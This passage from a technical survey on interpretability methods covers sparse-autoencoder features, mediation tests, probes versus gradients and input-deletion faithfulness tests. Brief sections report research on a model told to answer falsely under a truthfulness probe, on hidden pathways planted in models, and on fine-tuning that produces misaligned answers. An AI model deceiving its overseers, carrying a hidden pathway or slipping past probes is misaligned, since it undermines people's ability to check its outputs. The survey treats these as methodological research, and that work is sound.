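\text{total effect} &= F(x) - F(x') \\
\text{effect with A held} &= F(x) - F(x';\ A = a) \\
\text{effect through A alone} &= F(x) - F(x;\ A = a')
\end{aligned}$$

To hold A at its original value, the researcher runs the model on $x'$ and adds $(a - a')\,d_A$ to the activation vector, where $d_A$ is the direction of A. If A is active at several positions, the researcher has to do this at each one, or the token could still act through A at the others.

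The second and third lines follow Judea Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects, which *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) applies to image generation. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) applies Pearl's framework to language models, placing SAE features between the prompt's tokens and the output probabilities.

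The table gives the results for five invented models in which the token switches on both features.

| Output | Total effect | Effect with A held | Effect through A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A + 2B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 if both are on, otherwise 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 if at least one is on, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show why both effects are worth measuring. If the output needs both features, holding A on does not prevent the fall, even though A was necessary. Switching off only A does not change the output if either feature is enough, even though A could have produced the output by itself.

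Rountree and colleagues account for such cases with an interaction term:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \sum_j \text{effect through feature } j + \text{interaction}$$

In the fourth row, the effects through A and B are 3 each and the interaction is −3. In the fifth, both effects are zero and the interaction is 3. The direct effect is zero in every row because the token can reach the output only through A and B. Rountree and colleagues train networks with the same restriction, where the input can reach the output only through named concepts. In an ordinary language model, the token also affects the output through features the researcher did not test and through the reconstruction error.

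Some researchers report a single ratio instead. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a different kind of network, measures how much the effect drops when part of the network is held fixed, then divides that drop by the total effect. It treats values outside 0 to 1 as a sign of interaction, but opposing effects can produce such values too. If the output is 3B − A, and A and B each increase by 1, the total effect is 2 and the effect with A held fixed is 3. The ratio is then −0.5 even though A and B do not interact. The ratio is undefined for a word such as "superb" in the earlier example, because its effects through "praise" and "exaggeration" cancel and the total effect is zero. Reporting the effects themselves is safer.

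The full test takes four runs for one token and one feature. For 20 tokens and 50 features, it takes 2,021 runs: one on the original prompt, 20 with a token replaced, and 2,000 that also change a feature. The last group can start from the SAE's layer, which saves some computation. To save more, a researcher can first compute the chain-rule products described earlier, which are first-order estimates of the effect through each feature alone, and then run the full test on the pairs with the largest products. For A the product is zero, since the output does not depend on A.

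### What observed activations leave undetermined

Researchers often choose features by how their activations vary with the output across prompts, using correlations, differences between group averages, rank tests or linear probes. Guo and colleagues proved that, in general, no such statistic determines the effect of changing a feature.

A case with two prompts shows the idea. On the first prompt A and B are both off and the output is 0. On the second they are both on and the output is 3. Every function of the form

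$$F_t = tA + (3 - t)B$$

fits both prompts exactly. Ablating A on the second prompt lowers the output by $t$, which could be any number, positive or negative.

The general proof works the same way. Let $x_1$ be one of the observed activation vectors, and let $\zeta$ be a direction at right angles to every difference between observed vectors. Define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ produce the same data and therefore the same statistics. But if an intervention changes the activation vector by $u$ on average, its average effect under $F_\zeta$ differs from its average effect under $F$ by $u \cdot \zeta$. Unless $u$ is a linear combination of the observed differences, we can choose $\zeta$ to give the intervention any average effect.

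The proof assumes that the set of functions the model could be computing includes these altered versions. It also concerns directions in which the data never vary, which is a different problem from correlation. When A and B agree in only 90% of prompts, the other 10% make it possible to separate their effects, and a regression on A alone gives the wrong estimate only because it omits B.

Real data often cover only some of the directions in which activations can vary. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, each comparison used at most 11 prompts, while the activation vectors had hundreds or thousands of entries at each position. Typically, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering change lay in directions that the observed differences didn't cover. This figure reflects the small number of prompts per comparison, and more prompts would cover more directions.

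Access to the model's weights removes this obstacle, because a backward pass gives the slope in any direction, including those that no prompt explored.

### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues then asked why a probe and a gradient disagree. Let $\rho$ be the change in output that a linear probe predicts for an intervention, and let $\alpha$ be the intervention's first-order effect, averaged over prompts. They proved that the gap has exactly three parts. With some rearrangement, it is

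$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{v \cdot (\beta - \bar g)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(v - u) \cdot \bar g}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta - u)\cdot(g - \bar g)\big]}_{\text{varying edit}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change the intervention makes to the activation vector on each prompt, and $u$ is its average. The gradient on each prompt is $g$, and its average is $\bar g$. The vector $\beta$ holds the slopes from regressing the output on the whole activation vector. The vector $v$ is the typical difference in activation vectors between prompts whose probe readings differ by as much as the intervention would change the reading.

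The first part arises when the output responds nonlinearly, because a straight line fitted across prompts can then have a different slope from the model's average local slope. The second arises when other features vary with the probed feature across prompts but not under the intervention. The third arises when the size of the intervention and the model's sensitivity vary together. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount but can matter for ablation, which changes the feature more on prompts where it is more active.

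The table applies the formula to the A and B example and to two of Guo and colleagues' examples with a single number $x$.

| Case | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Curvature | Omitted variables | Varying edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $x^3$, with $x$ equally often −1 or 1, raised by 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3B, with A raised by 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Output $x^2/4$, with $x$ equally often 0 or 2, ablated | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

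In the second row, B is on average 0.8 higher in prompts where A is 1 higher, which explains the whole 2.4. The third row shows why $\alpha$ shouldn't be treated as the true effect. Ablating $x$ lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest, an average change of −0.5. The probe gives exactly this value, while the gradient gives twice as much.

### Results on four models

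Guo and colleagues compared the predictions in practice using GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. The 11 tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. Their selection method, FDFI, scores how much each feature's activation helps predict the log-probability of the answer, and is designed to allow for dependence between features.

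They compared prompts only within groups that shared the same task, answer and length, because answer and length are confounders too. In a probe fitted to a whole task at once, differences between these groups accounted for a median of 63–82% of the slope.

The table's first results column gives the median size of the gradient along a feature's direction as a share of the probe's slope. The other columns show results from ablating one feature at a time. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

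| Model | Gradient as a share of probe's slope | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Average error: gradient | Average error: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The gradient is clearly the better guide, but much of the probe's failure comes from reading only the last position of the prompt. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts that ablating it will have no effect, and the researchers count this as a wrong sign. This helps explain why the probe scores only 17–35%, when guessing the sign at random would be right about half the time.

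Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all positions. These probes rarely predicted zero, but their predictions were typically 3 to 18 times as large as the gradient's and had the opposite sign in 16–54% of cases, so position explains only part of the disagreement.

In the "Turkish" example mentioned earlier, ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first among the 39 it had selected for the task barely changed the answer's probability. The feature with the larger effect ranked 23rd. Ablating it made "Turkish" more likely, so the feature had been lowering the answer's probability. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

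A broader test compared ways of choosing up to ten features per task. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the features chosen by gradient attribution had a larger effect on held-out prompts than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope. The advantage over FDFI was less certain, because it appeared in 23 of the 28 combinations and the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

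### A probe for truth

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a setting closer to AI safety. They told Gemma 2 9B Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and studied a linear probe that reads truthfulness from the model's activations. They ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

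They then ablated equal numbers of features from three groups. Removing 16 features that appeared in both top lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on about 6%, and removing random features changed it on about 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading more than removing the shared ones did. The probe's reading therefore depended partly on information that the model hardly used for its answer.

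The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their gradients. The gap was also smaller when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones). Some probe-only features may have had little effect only because they were rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered activation in choosing features for the probe, the share of changed answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%.

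### What gradients settle and what they leave open

Other correlated features do not confound a gradient, because it measures the slope in one direction while the rest of the activation vector stays fixed. It shows whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower this output on this prompt, but it is less reliable for larger changes. When Guo and colleagues steered by each feature's maximum activation, the gradient was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the features FDFI had selected. At five times the maximum activation, the share was 65–74%.

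Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a way to detect such errors. For a change $\delta$ to an activation, the largest part of the error is usually the next term in the Taylor series:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. Their reliability score divides the size of this term by the size of the first-order estimate. A score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is safe, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The calculation needs one additional backward pass. It has to cover the rest of the network, since most of the curvature arises in later layers. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the neuron they were changing, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

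For the earlier S-shaped curve, the first-order estimate was 0.025 and the actual change was 0.98. The second-order term is 0.12, so the reliability score is about 5, a clear sign that the first-order estimate is unreliable. But adding the term raises the estimate only to 0.15. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into steps and correct each one. With five steps, the estimate for this curve is 1.00. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

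A second problem is that an intervention can create activations the model never produces by itself. In the opening example, holding A on while B is off gives a combination found in only 5% of prompts, and real combinations may be far rarer. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions, and even ordinary SAE reconstructions, move activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that natural inputs never use, and the result may then seem to confirm the researcher's explanation.

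In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could tell when a successful intervention had relied on a hidden pathway. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to interventions. Liu and Chen could not identify which successful interventions had relied on a hidden pathway by measuring the distance between an altered activation and the nearest natural one. On a pronoun task, this measure did worse than chance.

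A better check was to rerun the intervention while keeping later neurons within their ranges on natural prompts with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on unnatural activity. This check missed many pathways that kept every neuron within its usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem, but in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one optimised method's successes on one task did. Liu and Chen did not test single SAE features, so the rate for feature ablation may differ.

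### Correlated tokens

A word, like a feature, can correlate with an effect it doesn't cause. Suppose a feature detects exclamation marks, and enthusiastic reviewers usually use both exclamation marks and the word "superb". The feature's activation will then correlate with "superb" across many reviews. Replacing "superb" in a single review while keeping the exclamation mark would show that the word has no effect on the activation. Deletion, gradients and Shapley values measure how the model responds to changes within one prompt, so correlations across a dataset don't bias them in this way. But those correlations can mislead a researcher who collects a feature's most active passages and looks for words they share.

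Correlated tokens can still complicate scores for a single prompt, because a model may be able to recover a deleted word from its neighbours. In "San Francisco", "Francisco" alone identifies the city, so a low deletion score for "San" does not show that the model ignores the name. Deleting the two words separately and then together would reveal this redundancy. For a similar reason, Yu and colleagues object to scoring the words of a training example one by one.

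A token can also confound the link between a feature and the output. In the mediation example, the token is the common cause of features A and B. Even a perfectly controlled edit that adds or removes the token changes both features at once, so separating their effects on the output requires intervening on the features themselves.

### Whether SAE features are independent enough

If features were independent of each other, a feature's association with the output could not come from another feature active at the same time. Yu and colleagues treat SAE features as approximately independent and report that most pairs are only weakly correlated.

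However, features can be weakly correlated in pairs and still strongly dependent as a group. If one feature's activation is the sum of 150 independent features with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only about 0.08, but together they predict it perfectly. Guo and colleagues measured this joint dependence with the variance inflation factor, $1/(1 - R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a quantity's variance that the others predict. The median ranged from 78 to 142 across their four models, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.99. These figures are not directly comparable with correlations between SAE activations, many of which are zero, because they are based on how far the activation vector extends along each feature's direction. But the result suggests that counting weakly correlated pairs is not enough to rule out confounding.

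Making the features' directions orthogonal would not solve the problem either, because A and B could still agree in 90% of prompts.

Even an SAE that represented concepts accurately would have correlated features, because some concepts are themselves correlated. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic data for SAEs, includes correlated features because concepts that occur together in text tend to be active together. It also includes hierarchies like the one in which every golden retriever is a dog and every dog is an animal.

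*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tries to separate direct from indirect associations between features. It records only whether each feature is active and fits an Ising model, which computes the probability of any pattern of active features from one number for each feature and one for each pair. The number for a feature accounts for how often it is active. The number for a pair, called a coupling, measures the association between the two features after allowing for all the others. Couplings can identify groups of features that represent one concept together, which a researcher may then want to ablate as a group. But because the model uses only observed activations, a large coupling could still come from a token that activates both features, and it does not show whether either feature affects the output.

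Correlation can also change what an SAE learns. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when an SAE has fewer features than the model has concepts, it merges parts of correlated concepts. They consider both the shortage of features and the correlation almost certain in language models. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a similar effect when an SAE allows too few active features. On synthetic data with an average of two active concepts, an SAE averaging two active features learned the concepts exactly, while one averaging 1.8 mixed correlated concepts together.

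This mixing limits what even a correct ablation can show. Suppose the activation vector is $(1, 1)$ when concepts A and B are both present, and the output is three times the second number. A perfect dictionary would have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Suppose the SAE instead learns $(1, 0.2)$ for the first feature, because A and B usually occur together. With activations of 1 and 0.8, its two features still add up to $(1, 1)$. Ablating the first leaves $(0, 0.8)$, and the output falls from 3 to 2.4.

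The gradient would predict this fall exactly, and the mediation test would show an effect through the feature. A label based on the texts that activate the feature would name concept A. The feature's effect is real, but all of it comes from the part of B mixed into its direction. Rewriting the prompt to remove A but keep B would leave the output at 3, showing that A was not the cause.

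## Tests that change the input text

If the word "superb" activated the "praise" feature, the activation should fall when a researcher removes that word and survive when the researcher removes everything else. Two common measures of faithfulness follow this reasoning. Let $R$ be the set of tokens with the highest attribution scores, and let $s$ be the model's score for its answer, usually a probability. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the measures as

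$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the tokens in $R$, and $x_R$ contains only those tokens. High comprehensiveness means that the answer depended on the tokens. Sufficiency close to zero means that the tokens support the answer by themselves. Some papers instead report how much of the score survives, so that higher sufficiency is better.

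To test token-to-feature attribution, a researcher replaces $s$ with the feature's activation. This follows Nguyen's rule that a test should change only the inputs that could receive attribution and measure the quantity that the scores explain. A fall in the probability of "positive" would not show that "superb" activated the "praise" feature, because the word could have affected the answer in another way.

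Deleting "superb" also deletes the position where the feature was active, so it is easier to replace the word and measure the activation at the same position. If every edit switches the feature off, the activation is zero each time and all the edits look equally important. The feature's value before the threshold is applied still shows which edit lowered it most.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a review praises a film's "superb" acting and "excellent" music. Having at least one of the two adjectives adds 2 to the feature's activation, and having the word "acting" adds 1, so the activation is 3 for the full text.

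| Highlighted word | Activation without it | Comprehensiveness | Activation with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "acting" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Acting" does better on comprehensiveness and "superb" does better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur and argue that the choice of measure depends on what the explanation claims. Comprehensiveness is the relevant test for a claim that a word was needed. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) recommends reading the measures together, because when the highlighted words are enough for the answer but removing them changes little, the model could have used other cues, such as "excellent" here.

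The results also depend on how many tokens count as top-scoring. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages over every possible number of tokens and counts how often the model's prediction changes. The equivalent for a feature is to count how often it switches off.

Unlike these two measures, infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues also discuss, checks the size of the scores. For each edit, it takes the squared difference between the sum of the removed tokens' scores and the actual fall. In the earlier "not good" example, integrated gradients gave each word 0.75 and deletion gave each word 1.5. If the edits remove one word at a time, infidelity is 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0 for deletion. If the edit removes both words, infidelity is 0 for integrated gradients and 2.25 for deletion. The choice of edits can therefore change which method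 looks more faithful.

### How DePass performed

Hong and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to test explanations of model outputs from DePass, their method for tracking how much of each activation vector came from each input token. The model had to complete factual statements, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and identify indirect objects. For example, if a prompt introduces Eleanor and Deanna and ends with Eleanor wanting to give a watermelon to someone, the correct continuation is "Deanna". The researchers deleted tokens, joined the rest into a new prompt, and measured the relative change in the correct answer's probability.

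With Llama 2 13B Chat, deleting DePass's top tokens changed the probability substantially more than deleting those chosen by three gradient methods and three attention methods. When the researchers kept only the top tokens, the methods performed similarly, though the attention methods did slightly better. The researchers also chose the softmax rule because of a similar test. With Llama 2 7B Chat on the factual statements, deleting the top 10% of tokens changed the probability by 81% on average with that rule, and by 65% and 59% with the two alternatives.

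*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested DePass again on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and added a random ranking. It replaced tokens' embeddings with zeros instead of deleting the tokens. In the table, the number before the slash summarises the correct answer's probability after removing the top-ranked tokens (lower is better). The number after the slash summarises that probability when keeping only the top-ranked tokens (higher is better).

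| Ranking | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |
| DePass | 9.2 / 25.5 | 19.3 / 78.5 | 85.5 / 69.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 / 24.5 | 17.9 / 79.5 | 81.3 / 92.4 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 5.3 / 24.8 | 22.0 / 82.0 | 79.7 / 91.6 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |

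DePass did much better than random on questions about a passage but worse than random on film reviews. The softmax rule spreads credit more thinly as a text gets longer, which may partly explain the poor result on reviews. Jantsch and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their comparison may favour it. Still, a method's success on short factual statements is weak evidence that it will find the right words in a review.

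### Removing words that mislead the model

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues traced an internal direction back to the input. They added a false statement to a question, for example that a Korean speaker's mother tongue is French, and trained linear probes to distinguish truthful from untruthful prompts. They then used the probes to score every token in the prompt. An earlier method, TACS, deletes the tokens that the probes classify as untruthful. Hong and colleagues instead used DePass to find the input tokens that contributed most to the activation vectors at those positions, and deleted as many of these as TACS would delete.

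The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The model completes a fact in CounterFact and chooses between two options in TruthfulQA.

| Model and dataset | No added statement | False statement | After TACS | After DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
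| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct, TruthfulQA | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

DePass did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, all except the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. Both methods deleted the same number of tokens, so this advantage suggests that information often comes from a different position than the one where a probe detects it. DePass's attribution of the activation at "environmental" to the earlier word "climate" fits the same pattern.

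The experiment only indirectly supports the link from tokens to an internal direction. The target was the direction of a probe trained on labelled examples, not an SAE feature. The researchers also measured the accuracy of the answers, not the change in the probe's reading. Deleting "French" removes the wrong answer from the prompt, which could help the model whether or not it uses the probe's direction.

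### Damaged text

Deleting words produces text unlike the model's training data. Removing "superb" from "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" leaves an unfinished sentence, and a sufficiency test might reduce the whole review to "superb". If the feature's activation falls, the cause could be the missing word or the broken sentence.

Hong and colleagues' results on factual statements suggest that this damage can be large. Deleting only the 10% of tokens that DePass ranked lowest changed the answer's probability by 43.5% on average. DePass may have ranked some of those tokens too low. But these prompts are short, and removing a word such as "by" from "Audible.com is owned by" changes which words can come next, even though "by" doesn't help identify the owner.

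Many implementations replace tokens instead, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but the result then depends on the replacement. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared deletion with filling the gaps using tokens from other texts. They measured how much of the model's score survives when only the highlighted tokens $r$ remain:

$$\frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

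$s(\varnothing)$ is the score for an empty text. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, so 79% of the signal survives. Filling the gaps instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so 39% survives.

Basu and Chakraborty then compared each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores from Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the win rate for the same model was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). On the sentence task, explanations from Qwen 2.5 had a win rate of about 77% with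 both methods, which is stronger evidence that they were faithful.

Replacement can produce text such as "gorgeous a seductive an", which isn't natural English either, although it is presented as closer to the model's training data. When the two tests disagree, neither is clearly right.

### When a fact appears twice

Suppose a prompt contains "Marta lives in Oslo" and later mentions "her flat in Oslo", then asks where Marta lives. The model can answer from either mention, so each gets a deletion score near zero. Only deleting both would show that the model relied on the prompt.

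In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in long documents, where a sentence may repeat a number from a chart. They gave models six pages at a time and covered either the location a benchmark lists as the answer's source or every location they had found. The table shows how many initially correct answers remained correct.

| Model | Repeated fact, listed source covered | Repeated fact, all copies covered | Unrepeated fact, source covered |
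|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers, so losing content in general doesn't explain the difference. The results for repeated facts come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose inputs that contained copies. Some answers stayed the same even when the researchers covered all copies, partly because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

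Methods that remove many random combinations of passages split the score between copies. When Yuan and colleagues applied one such method to the text-only model, the listed passage scored about a third as high as a passage without copies, and all the copies together scored about as high as one passage without copies. Adding up the scores of passages that state the same fact can therefore correct the underestimate, but a researcher has to find the copies first.

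Removing every copy of a fact from the input shows whether the answer depended on that fact, but not which copy the model used. Removing one copy shows whether that copy was necessary.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove that if each part of a prompt gets credit only for information that the rest doesn't contain, exact duplicates both score zero. They consider this an advantage, because repeating an instruction then doesn't make it look more important. They give an everyday example in which two people tell a traveller to turn left and the first person should get most of the credit. But their result would give both people zero if the advice were identical.

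What a model learned in training can act as a hidden copy of information in the prompt. Deleting "Paris is the capital of France" from a prompt may change nothing, because the model already knows it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses this effect to identify where an answer came from. It removes each part of the prompt in turn and treats a below-average share of the total effect as a sign that the model relied on its own knowledge. In the Oslo example, this rule could wrongly suggest that the model knew Marta's address from training, because removing either mention alone has little effect.

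### Edits that keep the text natural

A minimal pair is two natural texts that differ in one relevant detail. Natural replacements make it possible to build such pairs, and paraphrases change the wording while keeping the meaning. For the film review, a researcher could compare these edits:

| Edit | Second half of the sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "but the acting is" | the effect of a missing word and a broken sentence together |
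| Opposite word | "but the acting is dreadful" | whether the feature distinguishes praise from criticism |
| Weaker word | "but the acting is adequate" | whether the activation depends on the strength of the praise |
| Unrelated change | "but the music is superb" | whether the feature depends on the subject |
| Paraphrase | "though the performances are wonderful" | whether the feature responds to the meaning or to the word "superb" |

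Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" keeps the sentence grammatical, but it adds criticism as well as removing praise. The criticism could activate other features strongly enough to push the "praise" feature out of a TopK SAE's active set, so a fall in its activation wouldn't prove that "superb" had supplied the whole difference. Testing several replacements makes it less likely that the result depends on a side effect of one word. Paraphrases test the feature's label more than the token scores, because a feature that detects only the word "superb" wouldn't respond to "wonderful" even if the token scores for the original sentence were correct.

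When a prompt repeats a fact, the test has to replace every mention consistently. Changing both mentions of Oslo to Bergen keeps the prompt coherent, and the answer should change to "Bergen" if the model uses the prompt. Changing only one makes the prompt contradict itself, so the answer shows which mention the model relies on when the two conflict. The model may use the mentions differently when they agree.

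### Random tokens and rare tokens

A large fall after removing the top tokens means little if removing other tokens would have the same effect. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets with two attribution methods. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the explanations did worse than random under deletion. Half of these had win rates above 45%, which is close to random, but others were clearly worse. Gradient scores often gave the most weight to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", and missed words such as "gorgeous".

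An explanation can have a high raw score and still do worse than most random sets. When Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to steps of written reasoning, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a commonsense task, but its highlighted steps beat only 19% of random sets. On the sentence task, they also found no detectable correlation between win rates and agreement with the words that people highlighted, so an explanation's plausibility to a reader did not predict whether it would pass.

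The same explanation can do better on one test than another, even when both tests compare it with random rankings. Integrated gradients beat random rankings on 91% of targets in Nguyen's deletion test, but on 78% when Nguyen started without the tokens and restored them in order of their scores.

Random tokens may also be a poor match for the highlighted ones, since attribution methods may favour rare words. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) had this problem with training data. It scored each token in a set of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. High-scoring tokens included words of certainty, such as "completely" and "safe". But the scores had a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the original model gave the token, so these words might have scored highly only because they were unexpected.

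They therefore divided the tokens into five groups by surprisal and compared tokens within each group. In Llama, words expressing certainty were still over-represented among the top tokens, typically by a factor of 1.86. In Qwen, the factor fell to 1.10, so surprisal explained most of the pattern. If they had compared the top tokens only with random tokens, they would have reached the same conclusion for both models.

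When Masud and Parvez excluded the top 40% of tokens from the training loss, a small Llama model gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they excluded the same number of random tokens. The top tokens were also harder to predict, which could explain the difference. Masud and Parvez note that a control matched for surprisal still needs to be run. In the film review, the equivalent would be to compare replacing "superb" with replacing other words that are equally rare or unexpected.

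### Models with random weights

Researchers first used random weights to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) randomised a trained model's weights and compared the new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. The gradient of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation.

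According to Sarpong and Commey, two early methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this test. A related test trains a model on shuffled labels and checks whether the explanations change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which do not modify gradients were sensitive to random weights in an image model.

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the model's weights to generate random scores would pass, because new weights would give new scores. Failing can be hard to interpret. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites evidence that some measures of similarity stay misleadingly high after randomisation because part of the input's structure survives. Gradient times input could have this problem with text, since the token embeddings are part of the score. If a researcher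 randomises the layers but keeps the embeddings, tokens with large embeddings may still score highly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, the feature labels and reconstructions from these SAEs scored about as well as those from SAEs on trained models. Token scores need a separate check because this result covers only labels and reconstructions.

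One way to run that check is to randomise the layers before the SAE, keep the feature's encoder vector, and recompute the token scores. The feature will often be inactive in the randomised model, so the scores should be computed for its value before the threshold is applied. If "superb" still scores far above the other words across many random versions, the highlight probably reflects the word's embedding rather than what the model learned in those layers. The explanation could still be correct for a feature that detects a single word, but the highlight would not be evidence that the model had recognised praise.

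## Tests that change the features inside the model

To test whether the "praise" feature led the model to answer "positive", a researcher has to change the feature itself and keep the text the same. A poor choice of how to change the feature can make a faithful explanation fail the test or an unfaithful one pass.

### A protocol for testing a feature

If a researcher runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction with one feature set to zero, the run lacks the reconstruction error as well as the feature, so it should be compared with a run on the unedited reconstruction. Alternatively, the researcher can add the reconstruction error back and compare the result with the original model. This is usually better when the SAE reconstructs poorly, because otherwise the test applies to a degraded version of the model.

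Researchers should edit a feature at the position that the attribution method scored. Studies of a feature across many texts usually measure its effect where it is most active, but that position depends on the SAE. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting values, so that each feature began as the same direction in all six. A feature was most active at the same position in two of these SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% by chance. Apparent differences between the SAEs on particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects, but this fell to 0.0% when Noël measured all six at shared positions. On Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. Two studies could therefore report different effects for a feature only because they ablated it at different words. To explain a single answer, the researcher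 should ablate "praise" at "superb" if the score was for that position, or at every position if the score was a sum.

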